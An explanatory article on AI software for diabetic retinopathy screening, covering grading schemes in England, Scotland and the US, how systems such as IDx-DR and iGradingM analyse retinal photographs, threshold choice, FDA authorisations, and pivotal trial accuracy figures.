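# AI screening for diabetic retinopathy: what commercial systems can do and where clinicians are still needed

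## What is diabetic eye screening, and which decision is given to AI?

Diabetic eye screening involves regularly photographing the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, in people with diabetes. It aims to find diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes causes to the retina's small blood vessels, while treatment can still protect sight. Traditionally, trained staff read the photographs. Commercial AI software can now do some or all of that reading, and health services differ in how much they use it. In the United States, a system may issue a screening result that no clinician has checked. In Scotland, software sorts the photographs before people see them, while in England people still grade every set.

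According to the UK National Screening Committee's evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), 33.8% of people in the UK aged 12 and over with diabetes had some retinopathy in 2017, and 12.3% had retinopathy serious enough to threaten their sight. About 4.5 million British adults had diabetes in 2024, three times as many as in 2000, and more people with diabetes means more photographs to grade.

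### How the damage develops

Persistently high blood sugar damages the blood vessels in the retina, so that they leak, close up or, later, grow where they should not. The first visible sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a small vessel that looks like a red dot in a photograph. Some microaneurysms leak blood, which appears as dark spots (haemorrhages), or fatty fluid, which leaves yellowish deposits (exudates). This stage is called background retinopathy, and eyesight is usually still normal.

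In pre-proliferative retinopathy the bleeding is more widespread. Veins swell unevenly until they look like a string of beads, and abnormal small vessels appear within the retina (intraretinal microvascular abnormalities, or IRMA). Parts of the retina are by now short of blood. If the shortage becomes severe, the eye grows new vessels to compensate, and the disease is then called proliferative. The new vessels are weak and bleed easily, and the scar tissue that forms with them can pull the retina away from the back of the eye. Both the bleeding and the detachment can cause permanent sight loss.

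Diabetic maculopathy is damage caused by diabetes to the macula, the centre of the retina, which people use for reading and recognising faces. Leaking fluid can make the macula swell (macular oedema) and blur central vision. Maculopathy can occur even when a person's retinopathy is otherwise at the background stage, so grading schemes score it separately.

Symptoms are a poor warning of diabetic retinopathy, because a person may see well while new blood vessels are growing, right up to the first serious bleed. Laser treatment and injected drugs are better at preserving sight than at restoring it. People can also have type 2 diabetes for years before a doctor diagnoses it, and the retina may already be damaged by then. The English *NHS Diabetic eye screening pathway standards from 1st October 2024* therefore measure whether services offer a first appointment within 89 days of learning about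 a new patient.

### What the camera records

A screening appointment in England lasts about half an hour. The *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* list a letter chart test, eye drops that widen the pupils, and photographs of the retina. Each photograph covers 45 degrees of the retina. Staff in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take two per eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, the pale circle where the nerve leaves the eye. Staff in Scotland take one per eye, centred on the macula, and use drops only when a small pupil has spoiled the picture. Most people there avoid the drops, but one photograph shows less of the retina than two, and even two leave out much of the periphery.

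The photograph is also flat, so it cannot directly show swelling, which thickens the retina. Graders looking for maculopathy have to rely on indirect signs, such as a large enough group of exudates in the macula, or microaneurysms close to its centre in an eye whose vision has dropped. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that uses light to build a cross-section of the retina, shows the swelling directly, but it is not part of the routine screening test in England. The UK National Screening Committee's *Using OCT eye scans in post screening pathway* (2024) describes its introduction at the next step, in the clinics that more closely monitor people whose photographs raised a concern.

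Flat photographs lead to both false alarms and missed cases. About half of the people whom English services refer for macular problems from photographs do not need hospital treatment, according to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Optical coherence tomography (OCT) use in diabetic retinopathy referral*. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared photographs with OCT in the same American patients. OCT found swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. Expert readers identified six of the 19 from stereoscopic photographs, which are better than any that screening clinics take.

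### Grades, and where the referral line falls

English graders give each eye an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for maculopathy, or a U if the photographs are too poor to grade. Researchers use a finer scale, the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, whose numbers are labels for levels of severity, not measurements. The English grading definitions of December 2025, *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, set the two scales side by side. American regulators and manufacturers use a third category, "more-than-mild" retinopathy, which Abràmoff and colleagues define as ETDRS level 35 or higher, macular oedema, or both, in at least one eye.

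| English grade | What the photographs show | ETDRS level | What happens in England | More than mild (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | 10–15 | Next test in 12 or 24 months | No |
| R1 | Microaneurysms only | 20 | Next test in 12 months | No |
| R1 | Haemorrhages or exudates as well | 35 | Next test in 12 months | Yes |
| R2 | Pre-proliferative disease | 43–53 | Surveillance clinic if lower risk, hospital if higher risk | Yes |
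| R3 | New vessels, active (R3A) or treated and stable (R3S) | Above 53 | Urgent hospital referral for R3A, surveillance for R3S | Yes |
| M0 | No maculopathy | Outside the scale | R grade decides | No |
| M1 | Signs of maculopathy | Outside the scale | Surveillance clinic with OCT, or hospital if higher risk | If there is macular oedema |
| U | Too little to grade | None | Examination in person if both eyes are ungradable | No result |

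In England, referable retinopathy means M1, R2 or R3. The English and American thresholds differ at level 35. An eye with microaneurysms and a few haemorrhages is graded R1 in England, and the patient is screened again in a year, but the same eye is referable in the United States. The terminology also conflicts, since the English document classes level 35 as mild disease.

Both countries' choices are defensible. The English document gives a 6.2% risk of progressing to proliferative disease within a year for roughly this level, compared with 11.3% and 20.7% for the next two levels up. Each country has to decide which of these risks justifies a specialist appointment. According to the trade magazine Optician, that threshold varies between countries with the supply of ophthalmologists and access to treatments such as laser.

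Scotland sets its own referral threshold but, confusingly, uses the same letters as England for its grades. In the Scottish *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance* (Gavin, 2025), R2 means another photograph in six months, R3 means a routine referral to ophthalmology, and R4 means active new vessels, whereas in England R3A is an urgent case.

An accuracy figure for screening software is only meaningful together with its target. A system designed for the American target would flag many English R1s, and an English evaluation would count each of those as a false alarm, even though the system had worked as its makers intended.

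### One set of photographs through the English pathway

Suppose a man's left eye has nine blot haemorrhages, which are dark patches deep in the retina, and his right eye is clear. A primary grader first looks at his four photographs and records the visible features by ticking them on a form. Rules in the programme's software then turn those features into a grade. Eight or more blot haemorrhages are graded as lower-risk R2.

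A secondary grader then counts only seven, and the software returns R1. Because the two grades disagree, an arbitration grader chooses the grade, which in this example is R2. The referral outcome grader, who is either the clinical lead of the local service or a senior grader supervised by the lead, then confirms the grade and decides where the patient should go. NHS England's *Diabetic eye screening* ranks the possible combinations of grades by urgency, and the referral for both eyes is based on the one that needs more urgent action. The man goes to a digital surveillance clinic, which will take further photographs, including of the outer retina, and see him every few months.

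If the primary grader records R3 or U, or sees signs of a different eye disease, the set goes straight to the referral outcome grader. Services aim to refer people with R3A within two weeks of the appointment, and those with R2 or M1 within three weeks. When both eyes are ungradable, the patient has a slit lamp examination, in which an examiner looks at the retina directly through a microscope.

Secondary graders see every set that a primary grader has marked R1, R2 or M1. The software also sends them a random sample of at least 10% of the R0M0 (normal) sets, according to PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening* (2015). (PHE was Public Health England, which then ran the programme.) Local grading leads must investigate any referable disease found in this sample. The rest of the normal sets are seen only by the primary grader, according to PHE Screening's *Diabetic eye screening software* (2016).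 If the primary grader had missed the man's nine haemorrhages, there is about a 90% chance that nobody would have looked at his images again before his next appointment, a year or two later.

So in the human pathway, one person's "normal" result already stands most of the time, and that person is a trained grader, usually not a doctor. This grading is the most obvious job to give to AI. It also takes up much of the labour, as England screened just over a million people in 2020/21, with at least four photographs each.

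### Accuracy, on 1,000 people

Two numbers measure how well a grader or grading system matches a reference standard, the grade that counts as correct. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test passes as clear. If 120 of 1,000 people have referable disease (close to the British figure for sight-threatening retinopathy), a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 108 of them and miss 12. It would also wrongly flag 88 of the 880 people without referable disease.

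| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 108 | 88 | 196 |
| Passed as clear | 12 | 792 | 804 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The test finds 108 of the 120 and misses 12. It also wrongly flags 10% of the much larger healthy group, which is 88 people. In total, it flags 19.6% of everyone screened. This share, called the screen-positive rate, determines how much work is left for humans.

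A patient with a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is 108 out of 196, or about 55%, so nearly half of the people with a positive result do not have referable disease. The negative predictive value is 792 out of 804, or 98.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a clinic that declared all 1,000 people clear without taking a photograph would be right 88% of the time.

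Predictive values also depend on how common the disease is in the population. If 50 people per 1,000 have the disease instead of 120, the same test correctly flags 45 people and wrongly flags 95, so only 32% of its positives are correct. In the American trial, by contrast, Abràmoff and colleagues deliberately enrolled extra people at higher risk, and 198 of the 819 whose results they could analyse had more-than-mild disease. The system flagged 173 of these and cleared 556 of the other 621. About 73% of its positives and 96% of its negatives were therefore correct, but neither figure would apply in a clinic where the disease is less common.

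Sensitivity also gives every missed case the same weight, although missing someone with new vessels is much more serious than missing someone at the mildest referable grade who comes back in a year. In the trial, the system missed 25 people with more-than-mild disease but flagged all 16 who had proliferative retinopathy.

### Autonomous, triage and assistive use

Health services can use the same kind of software in different roles. In autonomous use, the system issues the screening result without a clinician reading the photographs first. UPI (2018) reported that the first such product in the United States either detects more-than-mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye care professional, or gives a negative result and recommends rescreening in 12 months. Clinic staff still take the photographs.

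In triage, the system removes the low-risk cases and people grade the rest. Scotland uses triage, and its software passes to human graders every image set in which it detects any retinopathy and every set it cannot grade. NHS Scotland's *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* names two important break points on a screening scale, any retinopathy and referable retinopathy, and a triage system can sort at either. Sorting at any retinopathy is more cautious but leaves more work for people.

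A 2024 proposal for England would replace the primary grader with software. Secondary graders would read whatever the software flagged or could not grade, plus a random 10% of its negatives. The 2026 evidence review also covers a more limited option, in which the software would filter image sets before the primary grader and flagged sets would still go through every human stage. Neither is currently policy. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee restated that it does not recommend automated grading in the British programmes, and invited comments on the new evidence until August (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

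In assistive use, a person grades every case while seeing the system's output. Noriega, Meizner and colleagues (2021) treated this separately from independent grading in a randomised trial in Mexico, *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*. The separation is sensible because the result of assistive use depends on both the software and how the person uses its advice.

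In all three uses, the software produces a screening result and does not decide on treatment. The terminology can obscure this. The *Total Product Life Cycle* database of the FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes such products as software for "diagnostic screening", and the British review had to explain that "diagnostic accuracy" did not mean that the software diagnoses anyone. After a positive result, an eye specialist examines the patient, often with OCT, and decides whether the patient needs laser treatment, injections or no treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues likewise note that false alarms lead to an unnecessary appointment but do not increase the risk of unnecessary treatment.

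A false negative has no such safeguard under autonomous use, and the person goes home until the next test is due. The same happens under triage unless the case is in the sample chosen for re-reading. Assistive use is the only mode in which someone looks at the photographs of every person the software would have cleared.

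## How does a grading system turn photographs into a result?

A grading system receives a set of retinal photographs and returns one result for the patient: refer, screen again at the usual interval, or retake the photographs. The software checks that the photographs are usable, analyses each one for signs of disease, turns the findings into a score, combines the scores from both eyes and compares the outcome with an operating threshold. Products differ most in how they analyse the photographs. Some detect named lesions, such as microaneurysms, and combine the evidence. Others use a network that developers have trained on graded photographs without defining any lesions. The threshold also affects how many patients the system misses. At one German hospital, changing the threshold alone would have cut that number from 79 to 17.

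### Taking the photographs and checking them

IDx-DR, the system in the American trial, has an unusually detailed published design. A member of the clinic's staff takes the same two views of each eye as English screening staff do and submits all four photographs to the software. A first algorithm checks whether they cover the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If not, it indicates within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator can try again immediately. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with drops and has up to three more. If those also fail, the system returns "insufficient quality". The operators in the trial had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training, but Abràmoff and colleagues report that about 65% of participants needed only one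 round of photographs.

Scotland's software, iGradingM, locates the optic disc and the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the macula, to confirm that the photograph is centred correctly and to tell a left eye from a right. It then assesses clarity by checking whether enough small blood vessels are visible around the macula (Fleming, Goatman and colleagues, 2010, *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*). This test is sensible because a photograph too blurred to show small vessels would probably hide microaneurysms as well.

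Neither system analyses a set of photographs for disease until the set has passed these checks. RetCAD, a European product, gives each photograph a quality score from 0 to 100 and recommends referral if the score is below 25, but it still calculates a disease score (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025, *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*). Users can apply a much stricter cut-off. Researchers at a Japanese clinic, using an earlier version, accepted only photographs that scored above 90 (*Standardized evaluation of diabetic retinopathy using artificial intelligence*). Whether a photograph counts as ungradable therefore depends partly on the chosen cut-off.

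### Detecting named lesions

To find microaneurysms, iGradingM starts with the green channel of the colour image, where red lesions stand out as dark spots, and corrects for uneven lighting. A filter then separates dark dots from the long dark lines of the blood vessels. Many of these dots are harmless, so the software measures each one's area, its contrast and how likely it is to lie on a vessel. A classifier uses these measurements to identify the real lesions. If it finds any, or if the photographs are inadequate, the patient's result is positive.

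Dunbar, Halligan and colleagues describe Scotland's software, iGradingM, as a "rules-based autograder", while the UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review calls it machine-learning based. According to the technical description, engineers designed the filter and chose the measurements, and a fixed rule produces the final result. But the classifier in between learned to separate lesions from other dots using 35 photographs, in which people had marked 198 lesions. So iGradingM does use machine learning, but of an older and much more limited kind than the deep networks in newer products.

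The software's errors reflect its design. In an audit of 33,535 Scottish patients, Fleming and colleagues found that it flagged all 697 people with retinopathy serious enough for early recall or referral, but missed 31 of the 1,130 with referable maculopathy. They suggest that these eyes had clear exudates but no obvious microaneurysms. Dust inside a camera caused false alarms because it can look just like a microaneurysm, so the developers made the software ignore any apparent lesion that recurred in the same place in photographs from the same camera.

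Adding detectors for exudates and larger haemorrhages, to catch the missed maculopathy, has had mixed results. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011) tested a microaneurysm detector with and without these additions on 8,271 sets of photographs from south London. The microaneurysm detector alone flagged 583 of 587 referable cases. The combined detectors flagged 582, and also flagged 288 more people without retinopathy than the microaneurysm detector alone did. In an earlier Scottish study that they cite, the extra detectors raised the number of referable cases found from 1,076 to 1,098 out of 1,133.

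IDx-DR extends the lesion-based approach with separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages, exudates and other lesions. Most of these detectors are convolutional neural networks, which combine neighbouring pixels into small patterns and then combine those into larger ones. The developers trained these networks on more than a million small patches of retinal photographs. A separate algorithm, also trained on examples, combines the detectors' outputs into one decision about the disease. IDx-DR is therefore a hybrid that uses deep learning within a structure clinicians would recognise.

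Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this structure makes the system more robust because several detectors partly overlap. They also argue that it makes the system less prone to ethnic bias, because a haemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in anyone. Their trial found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but with only 198 diseased participants, it could easily have missed a modest difference. The design also makes some errors easier to explain. Specificity was lower in participants under 65, probably because younger people often have a shiny membrane on the retina's surface that can resemble exudates.

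### Learning from whole graded photographs

The alternative is to train a network on whole photographs and their grades, so that it learns which patterns predict the grade. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work well. The Google-led team collected 128,175 photographs from screening clinics in the United States and three Indian eye hospitals, and paid 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade them, with three to seven graders for each photograph.

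The network is a mathematical function with about 22 million adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a photograph and calculates a severity grade. The training software compares that grade with the human one and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over the whole collection many times. The team trained ten networks and averaged their outputs. For each new photograph, the result is a set of scores between 0 and 1, including one for referable retinopathy and one for whether the photograph is gradable.

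No one programmed a description of microaneurysms into the network. Gulshan and colleagues thought it had probably learned to recognise lesions anyway, but acknowledged that it might be using features that people ignore or have never noticed. These could include useful signs of disease, but also quirks of a particular camera, which is why the researchers used photographs from many clinics and devices.

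Both approaches have practical advantages. *A systematic review on deep learning techniques for diabetic retinopathy classification* (2026) found that hand-designed methods often depend on careful image preparation, which makes them less robust when the photographs vary. Lesion-based systems are easier to adapt to a different grading scheme, as *Automated feature-based grading and progression analysis of diabetic retinopathy* demonstrated with British and international grades. If a programme moves its referral line from one haemorrhage to eight, developers can rewrite the final rule of a lesion-based system, whereas a network that has learned only the old grades may need new labels. DeepDR combines the two approaches. Its developers used 466,247 photographs to train it to assess image quality, detect lesions and assign a grade (*A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across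 the disease spectrum*).

Retinal foundation models are a more recent development. Developers first train a network on a very large collection of ungraded retinal images, then use a smaller graded set to adapt it to a task such as finding referable retinopathy. Gulshan and colleagues instead started with a network that had already learned to classify everyday objects, which improved its performance. The main appeal of a foundation model is that adapting it may require fewer graded photographs. Developers still need a trustworthy reference standard for testing, and someone still has to choose a threshold. The published designs of iGradingM and IDx-DR do not use a foundation model. Poschkamp and colleagues describe RetCAD as a set of convolutional networks trained on two public image collections and the company's own clinical images.

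### How human grades limit the network

A network trained on human grades learns to reproduce them, including any mistakes that graders consistently make. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how common graders' mistakes can be. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Each specialist working alone had found only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy identified by consensus. Even a majority vote of the three missed 11.9% of them.

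The same team examined why a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the disagreements and artefacts, such as dust spots, for 20%. Another 16% were over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can decide whether an American patient is referred.

Random grading errors matter less than shared ones. If one grader misses a faint lesion but others catch similar ones, a network trained on thousands of examples can still learn the pattern. This is how a network can outperform routine graders. In Thailand's national screening programme, a deep-learning system had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 74% for human graders, when a panel of specialists set the reference standard (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*). But if most graders miss the same subtle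 sign, the network learns to treat it as normal, and a test that uses similar graders as its reference standard will count that error as a correct answer.

Having specialists discuss every photograph until they agree would be too expensive for a large training set. Krause and colleagues therefore trained their network on 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades, and used 3,737 with consensus grades to choose settings such as image size. Gulshan and colleagues had shrunk each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, a size at which a microaneurysm may occupy a single pixel or less. The new network used 779 by 779 pixels. Its advantage over the earlier network was greater when the team judged both against the consensus than against a majority vote, so a poor reference standard can also hide a real improvement.

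### Why developers' own tests look too good

Developers normally keep some photographs out of training and test the network on those. This checks whether the network has merely memorised its examples, but the test photographs may resemble the training ones more closely than photographs of patients elsewhere would. One of Gulshan and colleagues' two test sets came from the same American screening network that supplied much of their training data. The ophthalmologists who set the reference standard had also helped to grade the training photographs, and the researchers called for a further test with independent experts.

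Leaving out poor photographs also improves the results. At the more sensitive of its two settings, the Google-led team's system had a specificity of 93.4% on fully gradable photographs from the American test set. When the team included the ungradable ones and counted them as referrals, specificity fell to 84.0%.

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection, but the system's sensitivity in the trial was 87.2%, which is a better guide to what a clinic should expect. Abràmoff and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. In the laboratory, the experts who set the reference standard saw the same flat photographs as the software, so swelling that was invisible in those photographs could not count as a miss. In the trial, the experts saw stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Professional photographers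 took those pictures, while newly trained clinic staff took the ones for IDx-DR. The trial also enrolled patients before anyone knew their results, which left less room for selecting easy cases.

### From several photographs to one patient

Screening programmes need one result per person, but many networks score each photograph separately. The usual solution, as in human grading, is to go by the worse eye. The version of IDx-DR that researchers used in Vienna reduces four photographs to one result, the more severe stage of the two eyes (*Comparison of early diabetic retinopathy staging in asymptomatic patients*). The version in the American trial had only two levels of result, while the Vienna version has three: no or mild disease, moderate disease, and disease that threatens sight.

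Going by the worst photograph is cautious, but each extra photograph adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a network wrongly flags 6.6% of healthy photographs, as the Google-led system did at its more sensitive setting. If a healthy person has one photograph per eye and errors in the two eyes are unrelated, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.934², or about 12.8%. The true figure would probably be lower, because errors often occur in both eyes for the same reason.

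In a test on real photographs, Goatman and colleagues found that adding the disc-centred photograph to the macula-centred one made the microaneurysm-only software flag 688 more patients, of whom five had referable disease. The share of patients whose photographs human graders would not have to review fell from 38.1% to 29.7%. Specificity per photograph and specificity per patient are therefore not interchangeable, even for the same software.

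### Choosing the operating threshold

To turn a score into a result, someone must choose the threshold at which it counts as disease. With a lower threshold, the system finds more disease but raises more false alarms. Gulshan and colleagues reported results for the same network at two thresholds on their American test set. The higher threshold gave 90.3% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity, and the lower one gave 97.5% and 93.4%. In 1,000 photographs of which 120 showed referable disease, the system would find about nine more cases at the lower threshold and raise about 41 more false alarms.

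Systems that count lesions also trade sensitivity against specificity. With one older type of classifier, requiring three red lesions per eye instead of two lowered sensitivity from 82.6% to 72.6% and raised specificity from 87.1% to 95.3% (*Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*).

A common way to choose a threshold is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that is no better than chance. Poschkamp and colleagues tried this with RetCAD at a specialist diabetes centre in north-east Germany. Staff photographed patients' eyes without widening the pupils, and ophthalmologists then examined the same patients with widened pupils to provide the reference standard. RetCAD scored 1,618 patients from 0 to 5, and the ophthalmologists found more-than-mild retinopathy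 in 267 of them.

Under the manufacturer's categories, the referral threshold is a score of 2. The threshold that maximised the Youden index was 1.02, and the researchers also tested a much lower one of their own, 0.1.

| Setting | Refer above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 267 | False alarms, of 1,351 | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 2 | 70.4% | 93.9% | 79 | 83 | 0.64 |
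| Youden-adjusted | 1.02 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 35 | 234 | 0.70 |
| Customised | 0.1 | 93.6% | 69.1% | 17 | 418 | 0.63 |

(The counts follow from the published percentages. The paper's text gives 80 and 15 missed patients for the first and last settings. It also pairs the customised setting's sensitivity with a specificity of 66.5%, but that figure covers all 1,716 patients in the study, including 98 without photographs.)

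Switching from the manufacturer's setting to the Youden-adjusted one finds 44 more patients and adds 151 false alarms, or about 3.4 for each extra patient. Switching from there to the customised setting finds another 18 patients but adds 184 false alarms, about ten for each. If everyone without a photograph also sees an ophthalmologist, the share of all patients referred is 22% with the manufacturer's setting, 33% with the Youden-adjusted one and 45% with the customised one.

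The researchers recommended the customised setting, although it has the lowest Youden index of the three. That choice can still be reasonable, because the index doesn't account for the harm of a missed case or the number of appointments available. It gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a point of specificity, but many more people are healthy than diseased. In this group, one point of sensitivity is about 2.7 people with the disease, and one point of specificity is about 13.5 people without it. Maximising the index therefore means accepting up to about five false alarms to find one more patient. If only 5% of people had the disease, it would mean accepting up to 19. A hospital with ophthalmologists on site might accept ten false alarms for each extra patient found, while a rural service with a six-month waiting list might not.

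The manufacturer's setting looks poor here partly because of the photographs. An ophthalmologist who read them found only 78.2% of the more-than-mild cases, even after excluding photographs that were too poor to grade. The results for the two adjusted settings are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose both thresholds and measured accuracy on the same patients. They recommend setting a threshold once, on a representative sample, before a service starts using the software. A fair test of that threshold would then need a second group of patients.

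Not every product allows this kind of adjustment. IDx-DR's developers fixed its threshold before the American trial, and clinics receive a category, not a score that they could reinterpret. Local services can't choose the threshold, but the trial's accuracy figures describe the setting they use. An adjustable threshold needs more care, especially one as low as 0.1. About two-thirds of the eyes in the German study scored between 0 and 0.1, so a software update that raised low scores even slightly could send many more healthy people to an ophthalmologist.

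## Which products are on sale, and what may they do without a clinician?

In the United States, four products may tell a person with diabetes whether to see an eye specialist without a clinician looking at the photographs. They are LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt, AEYE-DS and, since July 2026, iPredict-DR. Each may check only for diabetic retinopathy, using cameras named on its label, in adults who have not already been diagnosed with it. Europe has more products, but a European certificate does not determine whether a health service will let the software work without a clinician.

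### The 2018 decision

On 11 April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx (now Digital Diagnostics). IDx used the De Novo route for new kinds of device because there was no earlier product with which to compare its software. According to Muoio's *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*, the agency called IDx-DR the first AI diagnostic system it had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation.

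The decision also created a category, the "retinal diagnostic software device", with conditions for every later product. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's text, lists them. A manufacturer must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values from tests under the conditions it expects in normal use, and measure how much results vary between operators and cameras. It must provide training in taking the photographs and check that the training works. It must also define in advance which software changes would be large enough to need another review.

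One such review came in 2022, when Digital Diagnostics replaced the part of IDx-DR that checks image quality. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company ran the new version on stored photographs of 850 people from the original trial. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, and the share of people who got a result fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Stored photographs are a fair test of the grading, but they can't show how an operator would respond to the new quality check with the patient still in the chair.

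The FDA gave several reasons for accepting that the system would miss some people. It considered the accuracy high, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch what an earlier one missed. It also expected patients to keep seeing an eye care professional for other conditions, who would find some of the missed cases. That last reason is the weakest, because autonomous screening is most useful to people who don't go to an eye specialist. According to the trade magazine Retinal Physician, fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes keep to the recommended eye screening.

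Later products have taken an easier route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR both used IDx-DR as the comparison. Substantial equivalence covers intended use, technology and safety, but does not mean that two products are equally accurate. The manufacturer writes the summary that the FDA publishes, so the numbers in it deserve more weight than the manufacturer's descriptions of its product.

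### The four American products

| Product and maker | First US authorisation | Cameras | Photographs per eye | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR (Digital Diagnostics) | April 2018 | Topcon NW400 | 2 | More-than-mild retinopathy detected (refer), not detected (rescreen in 12 months), or insufficient quality |
| EyeArt (Eyenuk) | August 2020 | Canon CR-2 AF and CR-2 Plus AF; Topcon NW400 since 2023 | 2 | For each eye, more-than-mild and vision-threatening retinopathy: positive, negative or ungradable |
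| AEYE-DS (AEYE Health) | November 2022 | Topcon NW400; handheld Optomed Aurora since 2024 | 1, with the option of 2 on the Topcon | More-than-mild retinopathy detected, not detected, or insufficient quality |
| iPredict-DR (iHealthScreen) | July 2026 | iCare DRSplus | 2 | More-than-mild retinopathy detected (refer), not detected, or insufficient quality (refer) |

The FDA cleared EyeArt on 3 August 2020. The American Academy of Ophthalmology noted then that Canada and Europe had already approved it and that it returned a report in under a minute. EyeArt is the only one of the four products that reports a second, more serious category, vision-threatening retinopathy, which the FDA (2023) defines as severe pre-proliferative disease, proliferative disease or macular oedema. A clinic could use this result to decide who gets the earliest appointment, but it is a rough guide. In the pivotal data,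 the 2020 version put 125 eyes in this category, and 38 of them belonged there.

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database dates the tabletop version of AEYE-DS to 10 November 2022, and the FDA added the handheld camera in April 2024 (FDA (2024)). The newest product, iPredict-DR, was cleared on 2 July 2026 (FDA (2026)) and is on sale nationwide, according to PharmaShots' *iHealthScreen Reports FDA Clearance of iPredict-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. News coverage has not counted the products accurately. The headline of Nordic Life Science's *Revenio’s iCare DRSplus powers first FDA-cleared AI screening tool for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) is wrong because the first such tool came eight years earlier, and Retinal Physician still counted three products earlier in 2026.

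The labels name specific cameras because the software's accuracy may depend on the camera. To add the Topcon camera to EyeArt's label, Eyenuk tested the software with Canon and Topcon cameras on the same group of patients. EyeArt raised false alarms on 34 of 250 healthy eyes with the Canon cameras (86.4% specificity) and on 22 of 248 with the Topcon (91.1%). The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the difference may be chance, but a clinic that uses a camera the label doesn't name has no evidence of how accurate the software will be.

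All four are prescription products, so a clinician is still involved. Under IDx-DR's label, physicians review the software's finding, not the retina itself, and advise patients about referral.

### People outside the labels

The current labels cover adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. IDx gave the FDA no data on children, and its trial enrolled people aged 22 and over. Its system is also labeled for stable patients without visual symptoms. Someone whose sight has recently blurred needs an examination regardless of any screening result.

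The labels exclude people already known to have retinopathy, and this restriction matters most in practice. English services rescreen people with background retinopathy every year, but an American clinic could not use these products to do the same under the current labels. A woman with a few unrecorded microaneurysms should get a result of "not detected" and can take the test again next year. Once an eye doctor writes "mild retinopathy" in her notes, the label no longer covers her, even though her eyes have not changed.

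EyeArt's first label excluded only people diagnosed with *more-than-mild* retinopathy, but the 2023 version excludes anyone diagnosed with retinopathy. In its summary, Eyenuk calls the wording "not substantially different" and presents the extra camera as the main change. For a clinic with many long-standing patients, excluding those already diagnosed with mild retinopathy could matter more than adding a camera.

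Trials exclude other groups too, so their accuracy figures don't apply to those patients. Eyenuk's camera study excluded people who had lasting visual impairment, blocked retinal vessels, earlier laser treatment or injections, or any surgery inside the eye other than straightforward cataract removal.

According to Innolitics, IDx-DR's warnings state that it does not look for other diseases, so a negative result does not rule them out, and that people with diabetes should have separate checks for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. If the software can't produce a result even after drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have serious retinopathy or a cataract and should see an eye care provider.

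### What the pivotal trials found

The makers of all four products used much the same design for their pivotal trials, the main studies behind their applications to regulators. Staff at the trial sites photographed each patient's eyes for the software, and a professional photographer took a more detailed set of photographs through widened pupils. Graders at an independent reading centre scored the detailed set on the ETDRS scale without seeing the software's result.

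| Trial | Counted in the accuracy figures | With more-than-mild retinopathy | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 819 of 900 people | 198 | 87.4% (81.9–92.9) | 89.5% (86.9–93.1) |
| EyeArt, 2020 version | 1,246 eyes | 178 eyes | 94.4% (90.8–97.6) | 86.3% (83.8–88.7) |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop, one photograph per eye | 462 of 531 people | 57 | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |
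| AEYE-DS, handheld, study 1 | 317 people enrolled | About 12% | 92% (79–97) | 94% (90–96) |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, study 2 | 362 people enrolled | About 12% | 93% (80–97) | 89% (85–92) |
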